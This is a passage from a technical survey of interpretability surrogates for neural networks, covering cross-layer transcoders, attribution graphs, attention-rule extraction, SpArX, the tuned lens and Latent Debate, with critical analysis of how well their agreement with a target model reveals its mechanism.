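where y is the MLP's real output for the same x. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most activations to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. A sparse autoencoder has the same design but learns to reproduce its own input, so it can show what a vector contains but not what the MLP does to it.

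Transcoders also make connections between layers easy to calculate. The residual stream is a running sum, so feature i in an early layer contributes directly to the input of feature j in a later layer by

aᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the decoder vector of i and eⱼ is the encoder vector of j. The activation depends on the prompt, but the dot product is fixed once training ends. If the dot product is 0.5 and feature i has an activation of 4, it contributes 2. With an ordinary MLP in between, the connection would depend on the state of every neuron, and researchers would have to work it out again for each prompt.

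The same method connects features to the vocabulary. The word pieces with the largest direct effect on one early feature of GPT-2 small included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Polish and similar surnames. Dunefsky and colleagues found this from the weights, without looking at example texts.

### Cross-layer transcoders

With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same idea tends to reappear in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven steps that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features. Their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduces such repetition by letting a feature read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. For layer l,

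a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l)·x(l))

ŷ(l) = D(1→l)·a(1) + D(2→l)·a(2) + … + D(l→l)·a(l)

JumpReLU outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and leaves larger inputs unchanged. D(1→l) contains the vectors that first-layer features write to layer l. All the layers train together, and the loss is

Σ ‖y(l) − ŷ(l)‖² + λ Σ tanh(k · ‖d‖ · a)

The first sum runs over layers and the second over all features. Here d is a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and k is a constant. Because tanh levels off near 1, the penalty comes close to counting active features, and a very active feature adds little more to it than a moderately active one. Without the factor ‖d‖, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

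Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. For Haiku the error was 21.7%, with 235 active features.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for a model with L layers needs L encoders and L(L+1)/2 decoders, so its size grows with the square of the depth. A 16-layer model needs 152 matrices instead of the 32 that separate transcoders would use. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT on Llama-3.2-1B with 65,536 features per layer, using about 20 billion parameters to explain a model with roughly one billion. People can hope to read such a large surrogate only because few of its features are active at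 once.

### Running the replacement model

Replacing every MLP with the CLT's reconstruction gives a replacement model, which processes a prompt from start to finish like the original. It keeps the target's attention layers, which run as usual. A small reconstruction error in an early layer changes the inputs to all later layers, and the CLT was not trained on such altered inputs, so errors can compound.

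Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the replacement model and the target had the same most likely next token. With their largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the two models matched on about 50% of prompts, more often than with per-layer transcoders. The test used only prompts where the target predicted the next token correctly and with less than 80% confidence. This excluded easy tokens, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Nguyen's backoff rules agreed with a small transformer on 56.7% of tokens, but that test included easy tokens, so the CLT's lower figure doesn't show that it predicts its target less well.

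The CLT is also not solely responsible for the 50% match. The replacement model's attention heads all come unchanged from the target, and they contribute to every matching prediction but remain unexplained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that the test used short sequences and a fairly small model, and that comparing whole probability distributions might give a different result from comparing top tokens. The survey lists the fidelity of CLTs on large models as an open question.

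### A match that is exact by construction

A surrogate that gives a different answer half the time is an awkward guide to any particular answer. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model:

1. Run the target on the prompt. Record its attention patterns, the denominators it uses to rescale vectors, and each MLP's output y.
2. Fix the attention patterns and denominators at the recorded values.
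3. Compute the CLT's reconstruction ŷ for each layer and token, and add the error term y − ŷ as a constant.

Each replaced MLP now outputs ŷ + (y − ŷ), which is y. The first layer receives the same tokens as in the target, its attention is the same, and its MLP outputs y, so the residual stream after that layer is also the same. The same argument applies to each later layer up to the logits, so the local replacement model must match the target exactly.

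This proof holds even if the CLT is a poor approximation of the MLPs. Suppose an MLP outputs (3, −1) and an untrained CLT with random weights outputs (40, 7). The error term is then (−37, −8), and the sum is correct. A CLT that always outputs zero would also match exactly, because the error terms would equal the MLPs' outputs. These surrogates have quite different mechanisms, and at most one of them could share the target's, so the match gives no evidence about mechanism. Their outputs can differ from the target's only when someone changes an internal value and lets the effects spread, as perturbation tests do.

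### Attribution graphs and their scores

The local replacement model is useful because it is almost linear. Its attention patterns and normalization denominators are fixed, so the only nonlinearity left is each feature's activation threshold. The input to a feature is therefore an exact sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. An attribution graph displays these contributions. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens. An edge's weight is the activation of its source multiplied by the total strength of the direct linear routes to its target.

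Ameisen and colleagues found two main paths in the graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports in general. The other runs from features for Michael Jordan to features about basketball, which raise the score for "basketball" and lower it for "football". The full graphs are far too large to read, so a pruning algorithm keeps only the most influential nodes. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph accounts for by about a fifth.

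Error terms appear in the graph as nodes with outputs but no inputs. Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on them. Both use the absolute values of the edges, rescaled so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens through features. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error terms, with more weight for influential nodes.

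Suppose an output gets 0.8 of its input from feature F and 0.2 from an error term, while F gets half its input from tokens and half from error terms. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Completeness is higher because the full 0.8 counts as explained, even though half of F's input comes from error terms.

Ameisen and colleagues give the scores of two graphs for one example prompt:

| Surrogate | Completeness | Replacement |
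|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Switching from per-layer transcoders to CLTs also brought the largest improvement of any change in method across many prompts. But on this prompt, completeness is almost equal, with errors supplying about a fifth of the input at a typical step in either graph. The gap in replacement scores seems to come mostly from the number of steps. On another prompt, the average path from token to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If each step keeps 0.80 of the influence with the CLT and 0.78 with per-layer transcoders, the expected scores are 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the actual ones. This calculation is rough because the path lengths and the scores come from different prompts.

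If it is right, the CLT scores better mainly because its paths are shorter, and those shorter paths are where its structure differs from the target's. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over several layers, but the CLT's graph does not. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the target also reinforces these features across layers, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful. A surrogate can therefore get a higher replacement score by skipping steps that the target takes.

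Draye and colleagues report comparable figures for open models, with replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These CLTs account for only 70–80% of the variance in MLP outputs, so they reconstruct less accurately than Anthropic's CLT for the 18-layer model, but their replacement scores are higher than the 0.61 in the table. The prompts and models differ, so these results don't rank the CLTs, but they suggest that reconstruction accuracy and replacement score can't substitute for each other. Draye and colleagues describe reconstruction error as a proxy for the replacement score, and found that training directly on that score gave unstable results.

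### What frozen attention leaves out

An attention pattern is a set of weights for how much each token takes from each earlier token. In the formula that Dunefsky and colleagues use for attention heads, an earlier token's contribution to a feature is

attention weight × (what the head copies from that token · the feature's encoder vector)

The attention weight is taken from the target's run, so the graph can show what information moved between tokens, but not why the head attended to the token it came from.

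This omission can remove the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues tried a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph traced the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", which is true but uninformative. The graph left out the mechanism, which older methods had already found, in which certain attention heads attend to a word that previously followed "Aunt". When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to features active near option B, but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year.

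The same problem affects other researchers who use the method. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, provide an open library that builds these graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters, and warn that the graphs often miss features relevant to attention. A CLT replaces only the MLPs, so its graph is not a full account of the architecture, and explaining the attention patterns takes separate work.

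### Rules for attention features

An attention head compares a query, computed from the current token's vector, with a key computed from each earlier token's vector. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) break both vectors into sparse-autoencoder features. For each pair of a query feature q and a key feature k, they calculate from the weights how strongly the pair draws attention to the earlier token and how much copying k from that token promotes a given feature of the head's output.

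If both numbers are high, the result is a skip-gram rule in which "k, then anything, then q" promotes the output feature. For example, one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small mostly follows the rule "If … then", becoming active at "then" if "If" came earlier.

Other rules require certain tokens to be absent. One feature responds to the ends of web addresses, through the pattern "://" followed by "com", but "twitter" earlier in the text suppresses the feature by drawing attention away from "://". Suppose "://" has an attention score of 2, "twitter" has a score of 4, and we ignore all other tokens. After the softmax, "://" gets e²/(e² + e⁴), or about 12%, of the attention it would have had alone. People who look only at examples that activate the feature are unlikely to notice this rule, because those examples don't contain "twitter". Friedman and colleagues confirmed the effect by inserting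 distracting words before examples for first-layer features, which lowered the features' activations. They also found a few counting rules, including a feature that responds more strongly when "games" appears several times.

About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most of the features well, but the fit was worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy because it measured only how well the rules separated the 100 texts that activated a feature most strongly from 100 random texts that did not activate it at all. It left out weak and moderate activations.

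These rules come closer than attribution graphs to explaining how an attention pattern arises, since they use the head's own query and key weights. But they cover one pair of features at a time, while the real score sums over a very large number of pairs. In later layers, the rules refer to features that other components produced, and tracing those back to words would require explaining the MLPs as well. Friedman and colleagues did not put the rules back into GPT-2, so nobody knows how well the model would perform with them.

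### Programs in place of attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, did put their substitutes back into the model. They recorded each head's attention patterns on simple children's stories and gave a summary of them to another language model. That model wrote a Python function to predict the pattern from the text alone, and revised it once after seeing the function's best and worst predictions. The programs could use standard language tools such as a grammatical parser.

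They score a program by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = Σ min(real weight, predicted weight) / Σ max(real weight, predicted weight)

The attention weights for each token add up to 1, so an IoU of 0.6 means the program puts three-quarters of its attention where the head does.

For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, the program that fitted best was one that the language model had written for a different head. Using that program instead of the head's own raised the average IoU from 0.46 to 0.61 in GPT-2 and from 0.28 to 0.67 in TinyLlama (the paper's main text gives slightly higher final averages). The library therefore seems to describe a few patterns that many heads share, such as attending to the first token, better than it describes individual heads.

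Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads with programs, starting with the best fits. They could replace 30–40% of heads before accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks fell significantly, and concluded that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. Their control makes this conclusion hard to accept, because deleting the same heads preserved accuracy almost as well until about half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. When a head is dispensable, replacing it with a program is unlikely to lower accuracy much, even if the program captures little of what the head does. The benchmarks could also miss small drops in accuracy, because with 200 questions each the standard error can reach 3.5 percentage points.

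Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, provides better evidence for the programs. On the children's stories, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them did, at every level of replacement in GPT-2 and Llama-3B. In TinyLlama, this was true only after about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. So the programs preserve part of what the heads contribute, at least on the kind of text that the language model was given when it wrote them.

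Even a program that matched the head's attention pattern perfectly would not explain how the head produces it. The head computes its queries and keys from the residual stream, while the program reads the words and perhaps runs a parser. If a researcher changed the residual stream below the head without changing the words, the head might attend to something else, but the program's pattern would stay the same. The program takes the head's place in the model and treats everything before the head as a black box.

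### Replacing features with sentences

Transcoder features are readable only to the extent that people can describe them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested such descriptions by using them to replace part of a model. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features on the sixth-layer MLP of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and had a language model write a one-sentence explanation of each feature. Llama 3 8B then used each explanation to predict how active the feature was on the last token of a passage of text. They replaced the output of the transcoder's encoder with these predictions and kept the decoder unchanged.

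Llama's raw guesses were far too high, so Paulo and Belrose rescaled them to match the overall distribution of real activations. When they replaced all the features, Pythia's loss was still about the same as with the MLP's output set to zero, which is roughly the loss of a Pythia model trained on 10–15% of the data. The transcoder alone, with its real activations, had already raised the loss to that of a model trained on 25% of the data. A variant that calibrated the guesses to the actual distribution did better than zeroing but still fell well short of Pythia's original performance.

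The main cause is false alarms. Only 32 of the 32,768 features are active on any token. With the explanations, Llama correctly identifies inactive features about 80% of the time, which leaves around 6,500 false alarms per token. Rescaling removes most of them, but also many of the correct guesses. A description such as "Polish surnames" can be right about the texts that activate a feature most and still be much too vague to replace the feature.

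This matters for attribution graphs too, because people interpret them using labels. Ameisen and colleagues admit that they mislabelled a "6 plus 9" feature as one that detects any sum ending in 5, and addition is an unusually easy case because they could check every two-digit problem. The labelled graph is therefore a less faithful surrogate than the numerical graph behind it, and figures such as the 50% agreement apply only to the numerical graph.

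### Rules over internal signals

A surrogate can also use a model's internals without copying its graph. Decompositional methods of the 1990s extracted rules for each unit and merged them layer by layer. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) instead uses one chosen layer and finds, for each neuron, the threshold that best separates one class of inputs from the rest. The neurons that do this best become true-or-false statements, and a decision tree combines these into rules for the class. To connect a statement to words, Geng and colleagues mask a keyword in the input and check whether the statement changes from true to false. They applied this to a six-layer transformer that sorts tweets by emotion.

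An evaluation on four small benchmarks compared NeuroLogic with ECLAIRE and CGXPLAIN, which, unlike NeuroLogic, work through the network's layers. NeuroLogic's agreement with the network's predictions was about two points below the better of these two methods on two benchmarks, less than one point below on a third, and 2.6 points above on the fourth. On the fourth, NeuroLogic took 2.3 seconds, while the other two took 175 and 285 seconds. Working through the layers therefore did not consistently improve agreement with the network's predictions.

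In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) translate a classifier's hidden states into scores over its vocabulary and record which words score highest at any token. A shared rule then uses a few of these words to classify the text. For one negative text, the recorded words included "worse" and "amazing", neither of which appeared in it. Averaged over six binary classification tasks, a rule using one recorded word agreed with the classifier on 76.7% of inputs, and a rule using 16 agreed on 88.8%.

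The internal readings add something to the surface text. On the five tasks with enough surface words for a comparison, one internal variable gave 80.4% agreement with the classifier, compared with 74.6% for rules over 32 literal words. Gao and colleagues also tested the rules on 281 inputs that the classifier got wrong. This is a much better test than overall agreement, because a surrogate cannot pass it just by being accurate. The J-Miner rules repeated 66.2% of these mistakes, and the word rules repeated 50.9%. When Gao and colleagues kept the same variables but refitted the weights to the true labels, the rules still repeated 63.7% of the mistakes and agreed with the classifier 88.7% of the time. Almost all the information about this particular classifier must therefore be in the choice and values of the variables, and very little in the weights that are supposed to show how it combines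 them.

NeuroLogic and J-Miner both leave out how attention and the MLPs produce the signals and how later layers use them. J-Miner's rules can also work without the real signals. Gao and colleagues trained a small separate network to predict the 0-or-1 readings from the text and fed its predictions into the unchanged rules. The rules then agreed with the classifier 91.1% of the time, compared with 88.8% for 16-variable rules using the real readings. When they also trained the small network on the classifier's outputs, agreement rose to 93.3%, but its predictions of the internal readings did not become more faithful.

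## Surrogates that turn hidden states into an argument graph

NeuroLogic and J-Miner use signals from inside a classifier but don't represent how those signals affect one another. An argument graph is a surrogate that represents both the signals and their effects. Each node has a strength, and each edge supports or attacks the node it points to. *Deep Arguing* (2026) defines such a graph as a set of arguments, the edges between them, a base score for each argument (its strength before the others have any effect), and a weight for each edge, positive for support and negative for attack. A fixed rule then computes every argument's final strength. The arguments don't have to be expressed in words. A node can stand for a neuron or a hidden state, and an attack is then a numerical effect that pushes down the strength of the node it points to.

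### Merging the neurons of a small network

An MLP is already almost an argument graph. Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2023), in *SpArX*, treat each neuron as an argument and use the network's own weights as edge weights. With activation function φ and base score β, an argument's strength is

s = φ(φ⁻¹(β) + Σ w·s′)

where the sum runs over the arguments that point to it. If β is φ(bias), this becomes φ(bias + Σ w·s′), the usual formula for a neuron, so the final strengths equal the network's activations. (The paper extends this to ReLU, which has no inverse, but its substitute for the inverse turns negative biases into zero. A neuron with bias −1 and input 2 outputs 1, while its argument gets strength 2. Storing the bias itself would fix this.)

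Rewriting a network as an argument graph therefore explains nothing by itself, because the graph is as large as the network. SpArX first makes the network smaller:

1. Run the network on a dataset and record every hidden neuron's activations.
2. Within each layer, group neurons that have similar activations.
3. Replace each group with one neuron, which gets the average of the group's biases and incoming weights and the sum of its outgoing weights.
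4. Read the smaller network as an argument graph.

To explain a single input, SpArX calculates the weights from samples near that input, using LIME's weighting.

One example in the paper is a network with four hidden neurons that learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The hidden activations are (1.7, 0, 1.8, 0) on the input (0, 1), (0, 2.3, 0, 1.5) on (1, 0), and all zero on the other two inputs. SpArX merges the first neuron with the third and the second with the fourth. Averaging the activations in each pair gives one merged neuron that outputs 1.75 on (0, 1) and another that outputs 1.9 on (1, 0), so a reader can see that each responds to one of the two inputs for which XOR is 1.

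Ayoobi and colleagues measure two kinds of error. Input-output unfaithfulness is the sum of squared differences between the outputs of the surrogate and the target. Structural unfaithfulness also includes the squared difference between each hidden neuron's activation and the activation of the merged neuron that replaced it. In the XOR example, the hidden layer contributes 2 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.4² ≈ 0.33, nearly all of it from merging the second and fourth neurons.

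Structural unfaithfulness compares the surrogate's activations with the target's, which few papers on surrogates do, but it does not test whether corresponding changes to the two networks have the same effect. SpArX is more likely than most surrogates to pass such a test, because it derives its edge weights from the target instead of fitting them to outputs. However, some interventions on the target have no counterpart in the surrogate. For example, the merged XOR network cannot predict what happens if only the second neuron in the original is set to zero.

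### SpArX against LIME

LIME has no hidden nodes, so Ayoobi and colleagues could compare only its input-output unfaithfulness with that of SpArX. The targets were MLPs with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, and lower numbers are better:

| Surrogate | Iris | Breast cancer | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.321 | 0.162 | 0.022 |
| SpArX, 60% fewer hidden neurons | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| SpArX, 80% fewer hidden neurons | 0.071 | 0.016 | 0.008 |

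SpArX also had much lower errors than LIME on networks with up to five hidden layers of 500 neurons. The paper concludes that preserving the network's mechanics also improves input-output faithfulness.

This comparison can't show whether that is true, because the surrogates differ in size as well as structure. The breast cancer data have 30 features, so a linear model like LIME's needs about 31 numbers. SpArX with ten neurons in each hidden layer has 442 weights and biases, and unlike LIME it can represent interactions between features. The missing control is a network of the same reduced size, trained only on the target's outputs. If it matched the target as well as SpArX does, the improvement in prediction agreement would come from size and non-linearity, not from copying the target's structure.

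The comparison with HAP, a pruning method, is more informative about structure. At 80% compression on the breast cancer data, structural unfaithfulness was 2.34 for SpArX and 116.20 for HAP. HAP is not designed to preserve activations, and Ayoobi and colleagues did not retrain the networks after pruning, which is normally done. Still, the result shows that compression alone does not keep the hidden layers similar to those of the original network.

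SpArX decides how to group the neurons in every layer from the original network's activations. But merging neurons in the first layer slightly changes the inputs to the second. *ILLC* (Kim and Lee, 2025) therefore compresses one layer at a time and runs the data through the compressed layers before grouping the neurons in the next. Kim and Lee tested nine network sizes on the breast cancer data, again with 80% compression. Compared with SpArX, structural unfaithfulness for whole-dataset explanations fell in all nine cases, by 0.2% to 9%. Input-output unfaithfulness fell in six and was unchanged in three. For a network with 20 layers of 100 neurons, structural unfaithfulness for single-input explanations was slightly higher than with SpArX (0.552 compared with 0.546). The gains are small and come from one dataset of 569 patients.

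### Reading a hidden state as a prediction

Kim and Lee leave skip connections, the additions that create a transformer's residual stream, to future work. *Latent Debate* avoids merging neurons by making each whole hidden state a node, but it must then reduce each state, a vector of several thousand numbers, to one strength.

It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's last step, the conversion of a vector into next-token probabilities, to the vector h from an earlier layer:

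logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

W is the unembedding matrix, which stores a vector for each vocabulary token. The formula amounts to assuming that the remaining layers add nothing to the residual stream. On GPT-2, the results are often sensible guesses that get closer to the final prediction from layer to layer.

The logit lens works much less well on other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. The lens also systematically favours some tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed from each other by 0.0068 bits. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025)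 also warns against trusting the logit lens's top predictions in early layers.

Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens first translates the hidden state with a matrix A and a vector b, which they train separately for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A·h + b)

Training minimises the KL divergence, which measures how far the lens's predicted distribution is from the model's final one. The tuned lens is therefore a black-box surrogate for all the layers after h, fitted to their inputs and outputs. As expected from its training, it predicts the final output much better than the logit lens.

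Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the tuned lens depends on the same information as the model. They found the directions in the hidden state that most affect the lens, erased each from the model, and measured the change in the model's output. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, a direction's influence on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the lens uses information the model also uses, but the model may use it differently. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) and *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026), the developers of a newer lens observed that the tuned lens can "skip ahead" to the final answer when the model still represents an intermediate step.

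A hidden state can affect an answer that a lens can't read from it, so a neutral reading doesn't rule out an effect. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, extracted directions from prompts that contained examples of a task, such as giving a word's opposite, and added them to the hidden states of models given no examples. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, this produced correct answers more than 10% of the time, even though the logit lens had the right answer among its top ten tokens less than 10% of the time at every layer. A simplified tuned lens closed almost none of these gaps between steering and decoding, while a small neural network trained as a decoder closed five of the ten.

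### How Latent Debate combines the readings

Chen and colleagues give the target model a statement followed by "The statement is True or False:". They take the hidden states of the statement's last token and all later tokens, at every layer except the last. They apply the logit lens to each state to get the probabilities of True and False relative to each other, then rescale these to an initial strength τ between −1 (certainly False) and 1 (certainly True). Like the log-odds of a yes-or-no answer, τ depends on the state's projection along a single direction.

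Within each layer, edges run from each token to the next. The last token's node in each layer also has an edge to the last token's node in the layer above. The top node of this last column gives the surrogate's answer. A node's energy E is the sum of the final strengths of the nodes that point to it, and its own final strength is

σ = tanh(E) + w·τ·(1 − tanh|E|)

A node with no incoming edges keeps its initial strength. The weight w is meant to reflect the token's importance. A separate language model, trained to measure similarity, compares the text with and without the token. The more the meaning changes, the larger w is.

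Here is a graph with three nodes, with w = 1:

| Node | Initial strength τ | Energy E | Final strength σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier token, upper layer | 0.20 | – | 0.20 |
| Last token, lower layer | −0.60 | – | −0.60 |
| Last token, upper layer | 0.30 | −0.40 | −0.19 |

For the third node, tanh(0.4) is 0.38, so σ = −0.38 + 0.30 × 0.62 = −0.19. The vote from the state nearest the output is True, but the surrogate outputs False because the lower layer's vote outweighs it. A smaller w makes the node's own vote count for even less, and with w = 0.1, σ is −0.36. The final colon could easily have a small w, since removing it hardly changes what a sentence means.

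Under this rule, a node's strength never falls when its energy rises, though the paper proves this only for the version without the token weight. A transformer need not behave this way, because a later layer can read a direction that favours True and respond by writing one that favours False.

Support and attack also mean less in Latent Debate than in SpArX. An edge is a support if its two nodes have the same sign and an attack otherwise, but the formula adds the incoming strength in either case. An attack in SpArX reflects a negative weight in the target model, whereas an attack in Latent Debate shows only that two readings disagree, and the target model may have no corresponding connection.

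Most of the graph's edges have no direct counterpart in the transformer. A transformer computes a token's state from the states of that token and earlier ones in the layer below, so states in the same layer do not feed into one another. With eight tokens and 31 layers, 217 of the graph's 247 edges connect states in the same layer. The graph also omits the residual connection from one layer to the next for every token except the last. Chen and colleagues chose this layout because it is easy to read, and say that including the missing same-token connections brought no clear benefit.

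### Agreement and what produces it

The tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B on six datasets with 500 examples each. Three of the datasets contain statements such as "Apple A5 was created by Google". The other three contain questions, which Chen and colleagues turned into statements by adding a right or wrong answer. They measured how often the surrogate and the target gave the same True-or-False answer.

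With Llama-13B, the graph agreed with the target on 96.6% of examples on average, compared with 90.0% for a majority vote over the same hidden states and 87.9% for averaging all the votes. The gap was smaller with Mistral-7B, where the graph agreed on 92.4% and a majority vote on 90.8%, a difference of about 50 examples out of 3,000.

An appendix includes a simpler comparison that uses only the vote of the last token's state in the second-to-last layer. This vote is the initial strength of the graph's output node, before other nodes affect it.

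| Target | Debate graph | That one hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 83.6% | 87.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 92.4% | 97.2% |
| Llama-13B | 96.6% | 95.4% |

For two of the three models, adding the rest of the graph to the single state lowers the surrogate's agreement. On Llama-8B's answers to TriviaQA questions, it falls from 88.2% to 74.0%, so the graph must have overturned at least 71 correct readings out of 500.

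The single state's good performance is unsurprising, because only one layer lies between it and the output, and that layer adds to the state without replacing it. Both surrogates also need the target to run through all but its last layer before they can make a prediction. Their agreement scores therefore measure how well they predict the final answer from a nearly finished computation, which is much easier than predicting it from the text.

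Some of the agreement may not depend on hidden states. In an earlier version of the paper, five surrogates (averaging, majority voting, the debate graph with and without token weights, and a denser graph) each agreed with Llama-8B on exactly 77.0% of the MuSiQue questions. The simplest explanation is that Llama gave the same answer to 77% of the questions and all five surrogates gave that answer every time. A surrogate that always gives the target's most common answer would be a useful baseline.

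Chen and colleagues accept that the single state often has better input-output faithfulness, but they prefer the graph because the single state ignores the model's internal organisation and so is "not structurally faithful". However, their experiments measure only the output. The initial strengths come directly from the target's hidden states, so they match by construction, and the paper does not compare the final strengths with anything in the target. SpArX at least compares each merged neuron with the neurons it replaced. Latent Debate assumes that its graph is structurally faithful, and the graph's wiring gives reason to doubt this.

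Chen and colleagues tried several richer graphs, some with connections closer to a transformer's, and agreement with the target model fell. The original graph agreed 84.3% of the time and the fully quadratic one 47.8%, which is no better than a coin toss. If the original graph's structure had helped because it resembled the target's, the graphs closer to a transformer should have agreed more.

This does not prove that a transformer's real connections are irrelevant, because the surrogate has no learned edge weights. A transformer can give almost no weight to most of its connections on a given input, but the debate graph adds every incoming strength in full. If a node has ten incoming edges from nodes of strength 0.2, its energy is 2, and the factor on its own vote falls to 1 − tanh(2), or about 0.04. With extra edges, readings from the early layers, where the logit lens is least reliable,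 can therefore outweigh those from the later layers. The original graph may agree better simply because it has fewer edges.

Chen and colleagues do not compare Latent Debate with black-box surrogates such as a distilled tree or a text classifier trained on the target model's answers. They concede that it has no significant advantage over simpler methods such as layer-wise probing, which trains a separate classifier on each layer's hidden states.

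### Disagreement between layers as a warning sign

The case for Latent Debate is stronger when it is used to detect errors. The surrogate needs no training, and a reader can see at which layers and tokens the votes conflict. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on features of the graph, such as the number of attacks and the variance of the strengths, to predict whether Llama-8B's answer is false (they call false answers hallucinations). They report AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen false answer higher than a randomly chosen correct one (50% is chance).

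The classifier averaged 79% across the six datasets, compared with 58% for the single hidden state that had agreed with Llama-8B more often. It also transferred better than SAPLMA, an established detector that trains on one layer's activations. After training only on common-sense claims, the debate classifier averaged 75% on five other datasets, while SAPLMA averaged 69%. Conflict between hidden states evidently provides information about errors that is missing from a single late hidden state.

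That information may come from the votes rather than the graph. In the earlier version of the paper, the variance of the votes alone gave an AUROC of 69% before the graph combined them and 68% afterwards. The number of attacks alone gave 55%, although it was the most important feature in the full classifier. The single-state baseline is also only one score, while the debate classifier uses several features, so a fairer baseline would train the same kind of classifier on the unprocessed votes.

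A surrogate that agrees more often with the target's predictions can be worse at detecting hallucinations. On three datasets, replacing the logit lens with the tuned lens raised prediction agreement from 86.6% to 93.2% but lowered AUROC for hallucination detection from 86.5% to 67.0%. This is probably because the tuned lens learns to predict the final output from every hidden state. The votes then agree more with the target's answer and with one another, which removes the conflicts that the classifier relies on.

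The better detector may not be closer to the target's mechanism. Early disagreement could accompany errors even if the later layers never use the signals that the lens reads. When Chen and colleagues removed the first 12 layers from the surrogate, detection changed by less than three percentage points on each of four datasets. Llama still ran with all its layers, so this tests what the detector needs, not what Llama uses. The appendices report no interventions on the target's hidden states, and the earlier version of the paper lists intervening on the model as future work.

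## What formal results say about inferring a mechanism from agreement

Many of these surrogates agree with the target at intermediate points as well as at the output. A transcoder predicts what an MLP adds to the residual stream, and SpArX compares each merged neuron with the neurons it replaced. How much such agreement reveals about the mechanism is partly a mathematical question.

### Matching the state after every step

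Olah gives the main argument for mirroring in an informal note, with low confidence. The note argues that each transcoder has to predict the target's residual stream after a single nonlinear operation, which leaves little room for it to compute the result differently from the target.

Olah's comparison with sorting is easy to work through. Bubble sort swaps neighbouring numbers that are in the wrong order. Selection sort finds the smallest remaining number and swaps it into the next position. This is the list in memory after each swap:

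| Start | Bubble sort | Selection sort |
|---|---|---|
| 3 1 2 | 1 3 2, then 1 2 3 | 1 3 2, then 1 2 3 |
| 3 2 1 | 2 3 1, then 2 1 3, then 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 |

The two algorithms' memory contents match after every swap on the list 3 1 2 but not on 3 2 1, so a match is weak evidence of a shared mechanism unless it holds on many lists.

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The surrogate's state matches the target's after every step, on a wide range of inputs.
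2. Each step is so small that there are few ways to carry it out.
3. The surrogate computes each state from the one before it.
4. A fixed rule determines when two states match.

For transcoders, the premise about small steps is doubtful. Even on the list 3 1 2, the two sorting algorithms do different work between swaps, since one compares neighbours and the other searches the rest of the list. A layer of a language model does far more than a swap. A transcoder can have readable features and a low error on its training data, yet compute the output by a different method from the model's, one that fails on other inputs, as in Olah's toy model with absolute values. Olah notes that this problem arose when researchers moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. Sparse autoencoders can make a model's computation hard to read, but they do not misrepresent it.

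Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) weaken the premise that each state comes from the one before. A program could sort the whole list at once, work out what bubble sort's memory would have contained after each step, and display those states one by one. Its memory would match bubble sort's after every step, but it would not be running bubble sort. A CLT can do something similar, because features that read the first layer can write to the MLP outputs of every later layer.

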